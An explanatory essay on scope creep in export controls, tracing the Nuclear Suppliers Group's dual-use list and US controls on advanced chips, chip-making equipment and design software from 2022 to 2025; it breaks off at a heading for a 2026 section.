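# Scope Creep in Controls on Tools That Make Controlled Technologies

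## What a control on tools is, and how it can spread

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons-related uses. Many dual-use items are machines, materials, software or know-how that are harmless in themselves but could be used to make something dangerous. A restriction on these is an upstream control. Governments adopt upstream controls because a state that cannot buy a weapon may try to build one. But a lathe that can shape a part for a uranium centrifuge can also shape parts for pumps and gearboxes, so a control on the lathe mostly affects people who have nothing to do with uranium. Scope creep is the growth of such a control beyond what its stated purpose needs.

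### The list, the licence and the catch-all

Governments first agree with one another on much of what they control. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) puts into EU law the controls of four supplier groups and one treaty: the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) sorts dual-use items into similar categories. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the dual-use list and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that contain it.

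An entry on a control list usually describes a thing by its measurable properties. One US entry covers valves that are at least 5 mm in nominal size, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. It is a nuclear entry, though its description does not include the word "nuclear". An exporter checks the entry's reasons for control against a chart of countries, and the same valve can need a licence for one destination but not for another. A product that falls under US jurisdiction but matches no entry is labelled EAR99, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* states that jurisdiction alone does not create a licence requirement.

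Catch-all controls exist because a list will always miss some items. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, says these controls apply when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when BIS gives notice of one. The nuclear version, in the eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, covers any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary one such as a desk lamp, if the exporter knows that it will be used, directly or indirectly, to make a nuclear explosive. BIS can also notify a company by letter, or by telephone with written confirmation within two working days. An exporter who knew of the forbidden use is not excused because BIS gave no notice. Officials then weigh whether the goods suit the stated use, whether the use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before.

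A list entry covers a few items regardless of what the buyer intends to do with them, while a catch-all covers every item but only for certain buyers and purposes. Much of the argument over upstream controls is about which kind of breadth is less harmful in a given case.

Under US law, a university laboratory or software firm with an international staff can be an exporter without shipping anything. Disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can be enough, as can a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* adds that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which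 only machines execute.

### Tools have their own place on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* divides the US list into ten categories, such as electronics, computers and aerospace. Every category has the same five groups: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. In electronics, a controlled chip falls in 3A, the machine that makes it in 3B, the materials the machine consumes in 3C, the software in 3D and the technology in 3E.

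The layout comes from CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc. The US rule *Export administration regulations* records that the missile regime adopted the same layout for its own list in October 1999.

Upstream control is thus built into the standard structure of a dual-use list. When an official adds a finished product to group A, there are four other groups that could also be filled. The layout doesn't require anyone to fill them, but doing so looks like completing the entry, so a new control on factory equipment can pass as routine editing.

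### Three tests that tie a tool to a controlled item

Control lists can describe valves with numerical specifications, but these work badly for parts, programs and knowledge. For those, drafters rely on tests stated in words to cover the ones connected to a controlled item and leave the rest uncontrolled.

"Specially designed" is the test for parts and programs, and for some whole devices. Under the US definition, an item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, or if it is a part, accessory or program for use with a listed item. On its own, the clause on parts would cover every screw in a fighter aircraft, but the definition releases fasteners, washers and springs; parts with the same function and form as those already in production for uncontrolled products; and things developed with no particular product in mind. BIS illustrates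 the performance test with a garage door opener. The opener sends a coded electrical signal, as does a device for setting off explosives, but it is not controlled because its short range and simple coding do not give it the performance described in the entry on detonating equipment. A maker who claims that an item was developed with no particular product in mind needs documents from the time of development to prove it, however ordinary the item is.

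Knowledge is controlled only if it is "required", meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Suppose a list covered ovens that reach 400 degrees. Knowing how to bend the casing, hang the door and wire the thermostat gets a maker only to 399 degrees, so that knowledge is not controlled, but knowing how to make the insulation that takes the oven past the limit is "required". BIS gives a similar example of a product controlled at 400 MHz and above, where only two of the five production technologies are "required" because they bring the product up to that threshold.

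This test offers less protection than people often assume. The definition allows different products to share "required" technology, so the insulation recipe is not exempt merely because potters also use it in kilns. The test is also only as narrow as the entry it is applied to. Where an entry sets no numerical threshold, as with aircraft specially designed for military use, any technology peculiar to the military version counts as required, "regardless of significance".

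The third test is whether the public can already get the thing. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A repair manual is published if it is on a library's open shelves, but not if it has only been given to one customer under a confidentiality agreement. Something sold for a price can still count as published, as long as anyone may buy it. The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can turn directly into a gun or its frame. Both involve code that a machine can act on, which is where the idea of "publication" is hardest to apply.

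### From bomb to lathe, and from chatbot to chip factory

In the nuclear case, a uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up most of the metal instead of the natural level of under one per cent. The enrichment plant needs gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward and the lighter ones can be drawn off. A centrifuge needs a rotor, a thin-walled spinning tube that flies apart if its shape is slightly off. A workshop needs precise machine tools to make the rotor and its fittings, and many of those tools need control software to turn a design into movements of the cutting head.

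Somewhere along that chain, the items change from specialized to general-purpose. Few people want a centrifuge rotor for anything but a centrifuge, whereas every industry that cuts metal uses machine tools. The law draws a line at about the same point. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the material, but doesn't define the phrase. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to work out what it meant, and became known as the Zangger Committee. Their list includes centrifuge equipment. General-purpose machine tools needed a different kind of list, which the NSG later produced.

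The AI chain is shorter, and it branches. The link closest to users is an online service, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. The service runs on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to work. Producing weights takes data, training software and large numbers of chips. The training software ranges from general libraries that anyone can download to a single laboratory's private code. The chips come from factories that use specialised chip-making equipment, which depends on its own parts, materials and software.

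The AI chain differs from the uranium chain in two ways. First, general-purpose tools appear much sooner. Training software is one step from the weights, and much of it is common property. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test even where the finished model is controlled, because they have so many applications. Second, the end product is less clearly something to control. The uranium chain ends in a nuclear bomb, so one can reason backwards from the bomb to the tools needed to make it. An AI service is mostly a civilian product, and Brockmann notes that states have not codified which military and security uses of AI pose overriding risks. Without some such statement, it is hard to show whether any tool earlier in the chain is worth controlling.

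### How a control outgrows its purpose

The most familiar way for a control to spread is up the supply chain, from a machine to its components. A buyer who cannot get the machine asks for its parts, and a government that has refused the machine is reluctant to supply them. The NSG guidelines, printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), state that transfers of component parts should not defeat the controls, and commit governments to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts". Governments still had no such definition after more than a quarter of a century of dual-use controls. A single provision can also reach very far, as the present US rules on chip-making equipment show. They cover certain machines built outside the United States and bound for China, among other places, if the machine contains a chip from a plant that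 is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. The government wants to withhold the ability to make advanced chips, but the chip that brings a machine under US law may be an ordinary one.

Controls also spread from objects to software and then to knowledge. After restricting a machine, a government restricts the program that runs it, then the drawings, then an engineer's explanation of the drawings. Each step has a reason, since a competent buyer with the drawings, for example, may not need to buy the machine. But each step is also harder to enforce and comes closer to restricting ordinary speech. Brockmann points out that intangible transfers are much harder for authorities to detect than shipments, and that authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to prove that a transfer took place.

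Controls can also spread by covering more purposes. The US nuclear catch-all covers a short list of activities, such as work on explosives or the separation of isotopes. The US military catch-all covers anything that contributes to the operation, maintenance or production of a military item, and its "end users" include anyone whose activities are intended to support a military end use. For China and some other countries, it applies to a set of otherwise lightly controlled goods that includes machine tools, cameras and information-security software. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending controls to foreign intelligence and security services and to Americans' support for them. Tongele and colleagues counted about 70 public comments on the two proposals, some of which asked for a narrower scope.

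A control aimed at a few countries can end up applying everywhere. The nuclear catch-all exempts twenty-two countries, most of them in Western Europe. By contrast, a rule in the EAR, as printed in August 2026, covers AI model weights produced abroad with controlled computing hardware, and its destination scope is "any location worldwide". It is unclear from the printed text whether BIS enforces the rule. Controls can also extend to more people. Under separate provisions, an American living abroad may not broker a sale for a chemical weapons programme, even if neither the goods nor the buyer has any connection with the United States.

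In the last form, a control spreads without anyone deciding to expand it. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing capacity, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS explains the volume in terms of racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. That volume holds 400 racks, so the double-precision limit works out to a quarter of a petaflop per rack. The limit stays fixed while hardware improves. Once ordinary commercial machines reach it, a definition written for a few exceptional installations covers a large part of the market.

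### Telling creep from a gap that needed closing

A longer control list is poor evidence of scope creep. The Zangger Committee's annex grew in 1978, 1984, 1985, 1990, 1992, 1994, 1996 and 2000. The 1994 changes added whole enrichment methods, but most of the growth was detail about equipment for a purpose that had not changed. An exporter may well prefer three pages of exact description to one vague line. The annex has also narrowed in places. In 2020 the committee clarified that graphite not intended for reactors was not controlled, and in 2025 it did the same for deuterium and heavy water.

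The NSG's 2019 revision is a better example because its chair gave a reason for each change. The group added targets for producing tritium, a material that boosts the yield of fission weapons. This was a deliberate extension, since the new entry covered an item that the list had missed on a known route to a weapon. The group also corrected a case of creep by interpretation. An entry on tritium plants could be read to cover every purification system that used metal hydrides, but the drafters had meant only those for hydrogen isotopes, and the new text limited the entry to them. Finally, the group deleted an entry on columns for heavy water production because an expanded entry on the stricter nuclear list had made it unnecessary, so merely counting entries would wrongly suggest that controls had loosened.

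A reader can ask the same questions about any proposed extension. If the item stayed uncontrolled, how would the forbidden user reach the forbidden result? Has anyone done it that way, or come close? How much else does the new wording cover, and did the drafters try a narrower version? If the control sets a fixed limit, when did somebody last compare the number with what shops and factories ordinarily buy? An extension with good answers to these questions is not creep, though it may still be unwise because it costs too much or because foreign suppliers will sell the item instead.

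Sometimes a government openly widens the aim of a control, for example from stopping nuclear weapons to slowing a rival's armed forces. The result is better treated as a new control. It may be justified, but not by the case made for the old one.

Scope creep can be identified only if a control has a precise purpose. BIS may put a company on its Entity List, a public list of parties with whom trade needs a licence, for activities contrary to "national security or foreign policy interests". The agency must have specific facts about the company, which limits whom it can list. But the phrase is nearly useless for measuring scope, because almost any tool is relevant to some interest of that kind. If a control on tools has no more specific purpose, nobody can show whether its scope has crept.

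## Deciding whether to control the tools at all: the nuclear dual-use list

Once a government has decided what its controls are for, it still has to decide whether to control tools or only the finished item. In 1976, advisers to the US Defense Department who were worried about Soviet factories made an influential early argument for controlling tools. Nuclear suppliers reached a similar position in 1992, after Pakistan and Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment for secret enrichment programmes.

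### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the advisory task force behind it. Four subcommittees, made up largely of company executives and engineers, looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Each concluded that a rival gains most by learning how to design and manufacture something. A country that learns to make jet engines, instead of just buying one, can build as many as it likes and then improve them. A government also can't take know-how back once a company has released it.

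The task force ranked seventeen ways of passing on technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which a seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, and trade exhibits came last. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data came fourteenth, in a group that the task force wanted to decontrol. Processing equipment came sixth when sold with know-how and eleventh without it. The members based the ranking on their own judgement and admitted that it was "obviously arbitrary", though the four subcommittees had agreed closely with one another.

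Among machines, the task force singled out "keystone" equipment, which completes a production line and lets the manufacturer make full use of it. If every other machine on the line is general-purpose, the keystone is the one worth withholding. A control on keystone equipment is much narrower than one on factory equipment in general. An official can also check whether a machine qualifies, because somebody has to describe the production line and show that the machine completes it.

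In exchange for controls on know-how, the task force wanted the government to shorten the CoCom list drastically and approve most product sales quickly. The licensing office was receiving more than 200 applications a day. About a tenth were for Communist countries, and the office cleared only 35 per cent of those within three weeks. The members accepted that some undesirable technology would get out under their plan. Many of them worked for companies that sold high-technology products, so they had an interest in looser product controls. Even apart from that interest, the bargain was weak because a government can add the new controls on know-how and keep the old ones on products. The Militarily Critical Technologies List, which grew out of the report, did not stay short.

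The task force also had little confidence in end-use statements, in which a buyer promises not to use a purchase for weapons. A buyer could sign one and still use a capable machine to make military parts, so the members wanted officials to judge equipment by its capabilities.

They proposed screening exports partly by asking whether the technology was changing fast. They wanted to preserve an American lead, and they thought controls did this best in fast-moving fields. Nuclear suppliers want to keep some states from having a capability at all, so an old machine can matter as much to them as a new one.

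### The gap in the nuclear rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The guidelines it published in 1978 covered nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. The negotiators knew the guidelines left out what British officials called "grey area" items, later known as dual-use items.

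*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to explain why the suppliers went no further. The main dispute was over whether to make sales conditional on full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities. France would not agree to this condition, the Carter administration turned to other forums, and the full group did not meet between September 1977 and 1991.

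Pakistan was already buying equipment that existing controls didn't cover, and it had functioning centrifuges by 1978. As early as 1976, British officials had information that it might be looking for inverters, which change the frequency of an electrical supply. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, but centrifuges need a type that runs at an unusually high frequency. The NSG was not meeting, so Britain asked manufacturers to stop selling to Pakistan, imposed its own control and approached other governments one by one. An official at the Department of Trade doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on non-nuclear trade. He gave way in October 1978, on the assumption that the government would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

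A US law passed that year required controls on dual-use nuclear equipment, and American officials spent the 1980s urging other suppliers to adopt them. As technical experts on the Zangger Committee added detail to the older nuclear list, they kept finding items too general-purpose for it. They put these on a "second track" and urged governments to do their best to control them. Carlton Thorne, the American official who later chaired the drafting of the dual-use rules, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1997) that this approach had been ineffective.

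### What Iraq bought

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme that included uranium enrichment and depended heavily on imports. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of the effort had gone into acquiring dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the "Trigger List", the NSG's list of specially made nuclear equipment. A supplier could refuse to sell a centrifuge rotor but still sell the forming machine and high-strength steel to make one without breaking any NSG rule.

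Many of the sellers were in the NSG's own member states. Strulak, the Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, recalled in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) that they had exported "vast amounts" of materials, equipment and technology that Iraq used in the programme.

Accounts differ on how far Iraq explains the new list. Stewart treats the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason the group met again. Thorne said that more and more suppliers saw the problem during the 1980s, that serious American talks on a common control began in mid-1990, and that a US delegation was touring Europe to win support when the Gulf War broke out. The dates support Thorne's account, since the meeting in The Hague that set up his drafting group took place in March 1991 and inspectors did not start work in Iraq until May. The war did help to produce an early agreement, as Thorne granted,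 but Pakistan had shown more than a decade earlier that an agreement was needed.

It is less certain that a common list would have stopped Iraq. M.S. Ayatollahi, Iran's representative to the IAEA, asked the 1997 seminar how thousands of dual-use items could have left so many supplier countries without their governments' knowledge. He suspected that some governments had deliberately bypassed the controls, and the Matrix Churchill affair, over British machine tools sold to Iraq, did nothing to dispel that suspicion. Strulak described buyers who exploited differences between national rules, hid the true use of their purchases and shipped them through third countries. A common list reduces those differences, but it does little to stop buyers who lie or governments that want the sale to go ahead.

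### Two sets of rules

Thorne's group held four week-long meetings over nine months. In Warsaw that April, 27 countries agreed on the result (Hansard, 1992), which took effect at the start of 1993. The new list had about 65 items, including spin-forming machines, high-strength steel, vacuum pumps, oscilloscopes and "frequency changers", the kind of device that Britain had tried to keep from Pakistan. The updated 1978 guidelines became Part 1 of the NSG's rules, and the dual-use guidelines became Part 2.

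Under Part 1, the sale of a specially made nuclear item triggers IAEA safeguards. Since 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state has had to accept these safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can receive significant new supplies. The buyer's government must also give the seller's government formal assurances, as the NSG explains in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

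Under Part 2, officials have to judge each sale instead, because a factory that buys a vacuum pump may have no nuclear material to inspect. Under the rules in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), they should refuse a listed item if a non-nuclear-weapon state would use it for a nuclear explosive or in nuclear fuel work outside safeguards. They should also refuse if there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to such work, or if the sale would go against the aim of averting proliferation. Before approving a sale, they should obtain a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it will be, and an assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will go into forbidden work. The mention of replicas matters for tools because a skilled buyer may copy a machine and use the copy.

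The NSG thus relied on the kind of promise that the Bucy task force had dismissed for manufacturing equipment. It had little alternative if it wanted sales to civilian industry to continue. Officials can at least verify a statement of location, but only if someone visits the site.

Members also notify each other when they refuse a licence for a dual-use item, and the others should not approve such a transfer without first consulting the member that refused. This "no undercut" rule makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to turn quietly to another. The second country may still approve the sale after consulting, whereas in CoCom any member could veto an exception to the embargo. Members keep the notices confidential because publishing them would alert the buyer that it needs to be more deceptive.

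The no-undercut rule encourages refusals. Unlike an approval, a refusal creates work for every other member that receives a similar application. A busy official therefore has good reason to follow an earlier refusal, even a mistaken one, and the buyer may never learn why the second application failed.

The 1992 text states that the guidelines "are not designed to impede international cooperation" that does not contribute to nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work. This is a statement of intent, with no time limit for decisions and no appeal. Other provisions give exporters firmer protection. The controls on technology exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Approval to export a machine also covers the minimum technology the same buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. The NSG now describes its dual-use entries as narrowly worded to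 cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". But the 1992 text left each supplier free to apply the guidelines to unlisted items, and the group added a catch-all in 2004.

Once Part 2 existed, some of its provisions spread to Part 1. The dual-use rules covered the technology for every listed item, whereas the older rules mostly covered equipment and material. Thorne called it ridiculous that suppliers controlled the know-how for making a remote manipulator but not for building a plant to extract plutonium. The group extended technology controls to the whole Trigger List in 1995. This closed a real gap, since a plutonium plant brings a country much closer to a bomb than a manipulator does. The objective of Part 2 has widened too. In 1992 it covered equipment, material and related technology. The later *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials,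 Software, and Related Technology* added software, though some original entries had already included specially designed programs.

### Four questions to answer first

The nuclear history suggests four questions to answer before controlling a tool. Can the forbidden item be made without the tool? How many suppliers does the tool have? What share of its buyers are harmless? Will the other suppliers join the controls?

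Iraq and Pakistan both bought equipment abroad, but this shows only that importing was easier, not that they could not have made it. In 1978 British officials counted Pakistan among the countries that could manufacture inverters if they wished. P. Rama Rao, the chairman of India's nuclear regulator, told the 1997 seminar that "technology denied is often technology gained", and listed reactor fuels and repair techniques that India had developed itself. India had an unusually large scientific base, but even Thorne claimed only that controls cause delay, which gives diplomacy time to work, and push the buyer towards more expensive or less capable equipment. A drafter should therefore ask how long the maker would need to find a substitute, and whether that delay justifies the burden of the control.

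Britain's inquiries about inverters show how to count suppliers. Stewart found that officials believed the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland made suitable inverters, and thought six other countries, including Japan and Canada, could. They did not approach a further group of potential makers that included the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil. Eleven governments is a manageable number to persuade. Such a number is harder to find for the list as a whole, because by 1997 Thorne reckoned that most countries could produce at least one item on the NSG's two lists.

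The share of controlled sales that are harmless depends partly on how the control is drafted. Most inverters go to ordinary industry, but a control limited to high operating frequencies doesn't affect most of those buyers. Oscilloscopes and vacuum pumps are harder to separate this way, because laboratories everywhere use them and even the fast or powerful models have civilian buyers. According to figures published by the NSG for 1993 to 1996, its members approved almost all licence applications, which means the suppliers themselves judged nearly every applicant harmless. This suggests that the controls blocked little trade, but also that a great many harmless sales had to go through a licensing office so that officials could catch a few harmful ones.

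The answer about other suppliers changed most between 1978 and 1992. In 1978 the NSG was not meeting, and British officials were wary even of raising Pakistan with Moscow. In 1991 all 26 states that followed the guidelines, from East and West, met in The Hague. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea were still outside, but Argentina accepted both sets of guidelines in December 1992 and Brazil joined in 1996. The group now has 48 members. India and Pakistan have applied, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the NSG has turned them down because they are not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

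Given these answers, the 1992 decision was sound for a tool like the high-frequency inverter. A weapons programme had bought it, few countries were known to make it, drafters could distinguish it from ordinary models, and the known makers had joined. The case for controlling the most general items on the list was weaker and depended on the technical limits in each entry.

### Objections from sellers and buyers

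Exporters complained about delays and lost business. The industry members of the Bucy task force thought that the United States processed licences more slowly and strictly than its allies did. In 1987 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found more lasting damage, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Buyers were looking for other sources of goods that the United States controlled, partly because of cost and delay but mainly because they no longer considered it a reliable supplier. The committee attributed that view partly to American efforts to control oil and gas equipment despite strong opposition from allies.

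The committee cited estimates from the Defense Department, which favoured controls, that the Soviet military would save up to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the restricted technology, and that the United States would have to spend between $7.3 billion and $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. Given their source and their focus on the Soviet Union, these estimates provide little evidence about the value of the nuclear list.

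The NSG replied to exporters that common rules would stop suppliers from competing by asking fewer questions. Such rules help a company that would otherwise lose a sale to a less careful foreign rival. But they do not shorten the wait for a licence, and they fail where a capable supplier stays outside the group.

Developing countries objected to who was making the rules, and some called the NSG a cartel. Ayatollahi, who stressed that he was not necessarily giving his government's position, pointed out that buyers had signed a binding treaty and accepted inspection, yet their access to technology depended on an informal group of sellers. Article IV of the treaty promises cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy. Ayatollahi would have preferred the IAEA to draw up the lists. He also argued that technical criteria are futile if governments then decide licences for political reasons.

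The NSG replies that it takes no collective decisions on licences and that its members have refused few parties to the treaty. In its 2026 account it adds that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, but it gives no numbers. Ayatollahi had found the earlier approval figures misleading because members traded mostly with one another. By his count, 415 of the world's 442 nuclear power plants were in NSG countries. Power plants are a poor measure of trade in pumps or machine tools, but he was right that an overall approval rate shows little about how outsiders fare. Totals of refusals by destination and type of item would show more, and the group could publish them without naming buyers.

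Brazil's experience offers some support to both sides. Carmen Moura, a Brazilian diplomat, told the same seminar that her country's non-proliferation policy, developed jointly with Argentina, had put both countries in a much better position to negotiate access to sensitive technology. She saw the NSG as a way to make nuclear trade easier as well as to regulate it. A critic could answer that Brazil gained a say in the rules only after accepting them.

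## Deciding how far up the chain to go: chips and the equipment that makes them

A government that controls a tool must also decide whether to control what is used to make it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) settled this question for its first dual-use list during nine months of drafting. The United States has been revising its answer for advanced computer chips since October 2022. Its controls began with chips and chip-making machines and now extend to memory, foreign factories and computing power rented over the internet.

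Making an advanced chip takes several industries. Engineers design the chip with specialised software. A factory then builds it in layers on a disc of silicon, using lithography machines to project the circuit patterns and other machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. The finished processor goes into a package with fast memory, and a data centre connects thousands of these packages. A Chinese company that wants computing power could therefore buy chips, send a design to a foreign factory, make chips at home on foreign machines, build its own machines, or rent chips in another country. US officials have tried to restrict all of these routes.

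### October 2022: chips, factories and toolmakers

The first rules took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added certain high-performance chips, and computers that contain them, to the control list for China and set a presumption that officials would refuse most licences. It also listed the most advanced chip-making machines. BIS said it acted because China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Controlling chips alone would have left China free to make its own, so BIS treated domestic production as part of the same problem.

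BIS also added a catch-all control on goods for Chinese factories that made certain advanced chips. The agency's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists them: logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. Another provision covered items for developing or producing chip-making equipment in China. From the start, then, the controls covered chips, the machines that make them, and the items needed to build those machines.

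Under the NSG's dual-use rules, officials ask whether a particular buyer is likely to divert a machine. BIS made its controls this broad because it concluded that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, had made such questions much harder to answer. It required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Once a government stops trying to tell buyers apart, whether harmless trade can go ahead depends almost entirely on the technical limits, so a badly chosen limit does far more damage.

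### How US law covers goods made abroad

BIS noted that many supercomputer parts based on American technology came from factories outside the United States, so ordinary export controls would not keep them from China. It relied instead on foreign direct product rules, which bring some foreign goods under US law because they were made with American technology or software.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI processor for a Chinese customer. The processor contains no American parts and never enters the United States. Under the 2022 rule it still needs a US licence if it meets the performance limits on the US list, the seller knows it is going to China, and it has a specified link to American technology or software. The link exists if the processor, the factory, or a major component of the factory is a direct product of that technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses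 some American equipment, so in practice this last condition excludes very little.

Under the rule, even a company headquartered in China needs a US licence to send its advanced chip technology abroad for production if it developed the chip with certain American software. BIS justified this by pointing to Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting the Chinese military.

Foreign direct product rules make foreign availability less of an obstacle, since a foreign supplier that depends on American tools cannot freely take an order that an American company must refuse. They also give that supplier a reason to look for non-American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges that many commenters feared companies would design American content out of their products. BIS responded by requiring American exporters to identify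 controlled chips on their invoices, which saves foreign manufacturers some work but leaves them with the same incentive to avoid American content.

### New limits and new countries, then memory

The 2022 limit on chips depended partly on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its processors with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test, the National Law Review reported, and set new limits. Exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below those limits, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, while chips for consumer products were covered by an exemption.

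The 2023 rules also extended licensing well beyond China. BIS would now presume denial for chip exports to any country under a US arms embargo. For another group of countries, it required licences but generally presumed approval, because its concern was that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The rules applied the equipment controls to 21 more countries. Chinese companies also needed licences to obtain advanced chips for their sites in other countries, since they could otherwise train AI models in data centres abroad.

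BIS had received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rules. One commenter thought that only a small group of experts could fully understand them and that other companies would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rules, but it simplified the chip limits. It also made the list more exact by replacing a broad clause on products containing advanced chips with additions to nine specific entries. The same revision extended the controls to more countries.

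In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which controlled certain high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. BIS explained that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory. The same package covered 24 more types of chip-making equipment and three types of related software, and added 140 parties to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The package also introduced the foreign direct product rule for foreign-built machines that contain certain chips.

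BIS cited China's response to its earlier rules as a reason for the equipment controls. China was funding its own equipment makers, supporting research and building alternative suppliers. The agency's concern had also grown since 2022, when it objected to China's ability to make advanced chips for military and surveillance uses. It now described an "independent and controllable" Chinese chip industry as critical to China's plan for a world-class military. The new entries still concerned advanced chips, but that argument could justify a control on almost anything a chip industry uses.

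A further rule in January 2025 shifted some of the burden of proof to factories. BIS presented it as a response to public requests for due-diligence procedures. According to a law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's main provision is a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. A factory handling designs from an unapproved company has to overcome that presumption.

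### Chip-design software and the trade talks

In August 2022 BIS began controlling chip-design software for gate-all-around transistors, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed. BIS expected this new transistor structure to make chips 50 per cent faster and inherently resistant to radiation. In December 2024 the agency added that a software key, which unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, has the same classification as the program. BIS called this a clarification, but in practice a Chinese customer that already had a controlled program could lose the use of it when the key expired.

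In May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters to the leading suppliers, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring them to get licences before supplying chip-design software to customers in China. The requirement covered software for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. Because BIS used private letters instead of a public rule, outsiders learned of the requirement from the companies and the press and had no published analysis to examine. BIS withdrew the letters in early July, after trade talks in which the United States had pressed China to resume exports of rare earths.

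A similar exchange followed that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then in November suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year. In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of several other minerals, including gallium, germanium and antimony. China had stopped selling those three to the United States in retaliation for the December 2024 rules (Holland & Knight, 2024).

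Once controls become useful in bargaining, officials have a reason to add them that is unrelated to what the controlled item can do. If the government would trade a control for minerals, a critic could ask how necessary the control was, though a negotiator could answer that the minerals matter to national security too.

### 2026: easier sales and stricter rules on remote use

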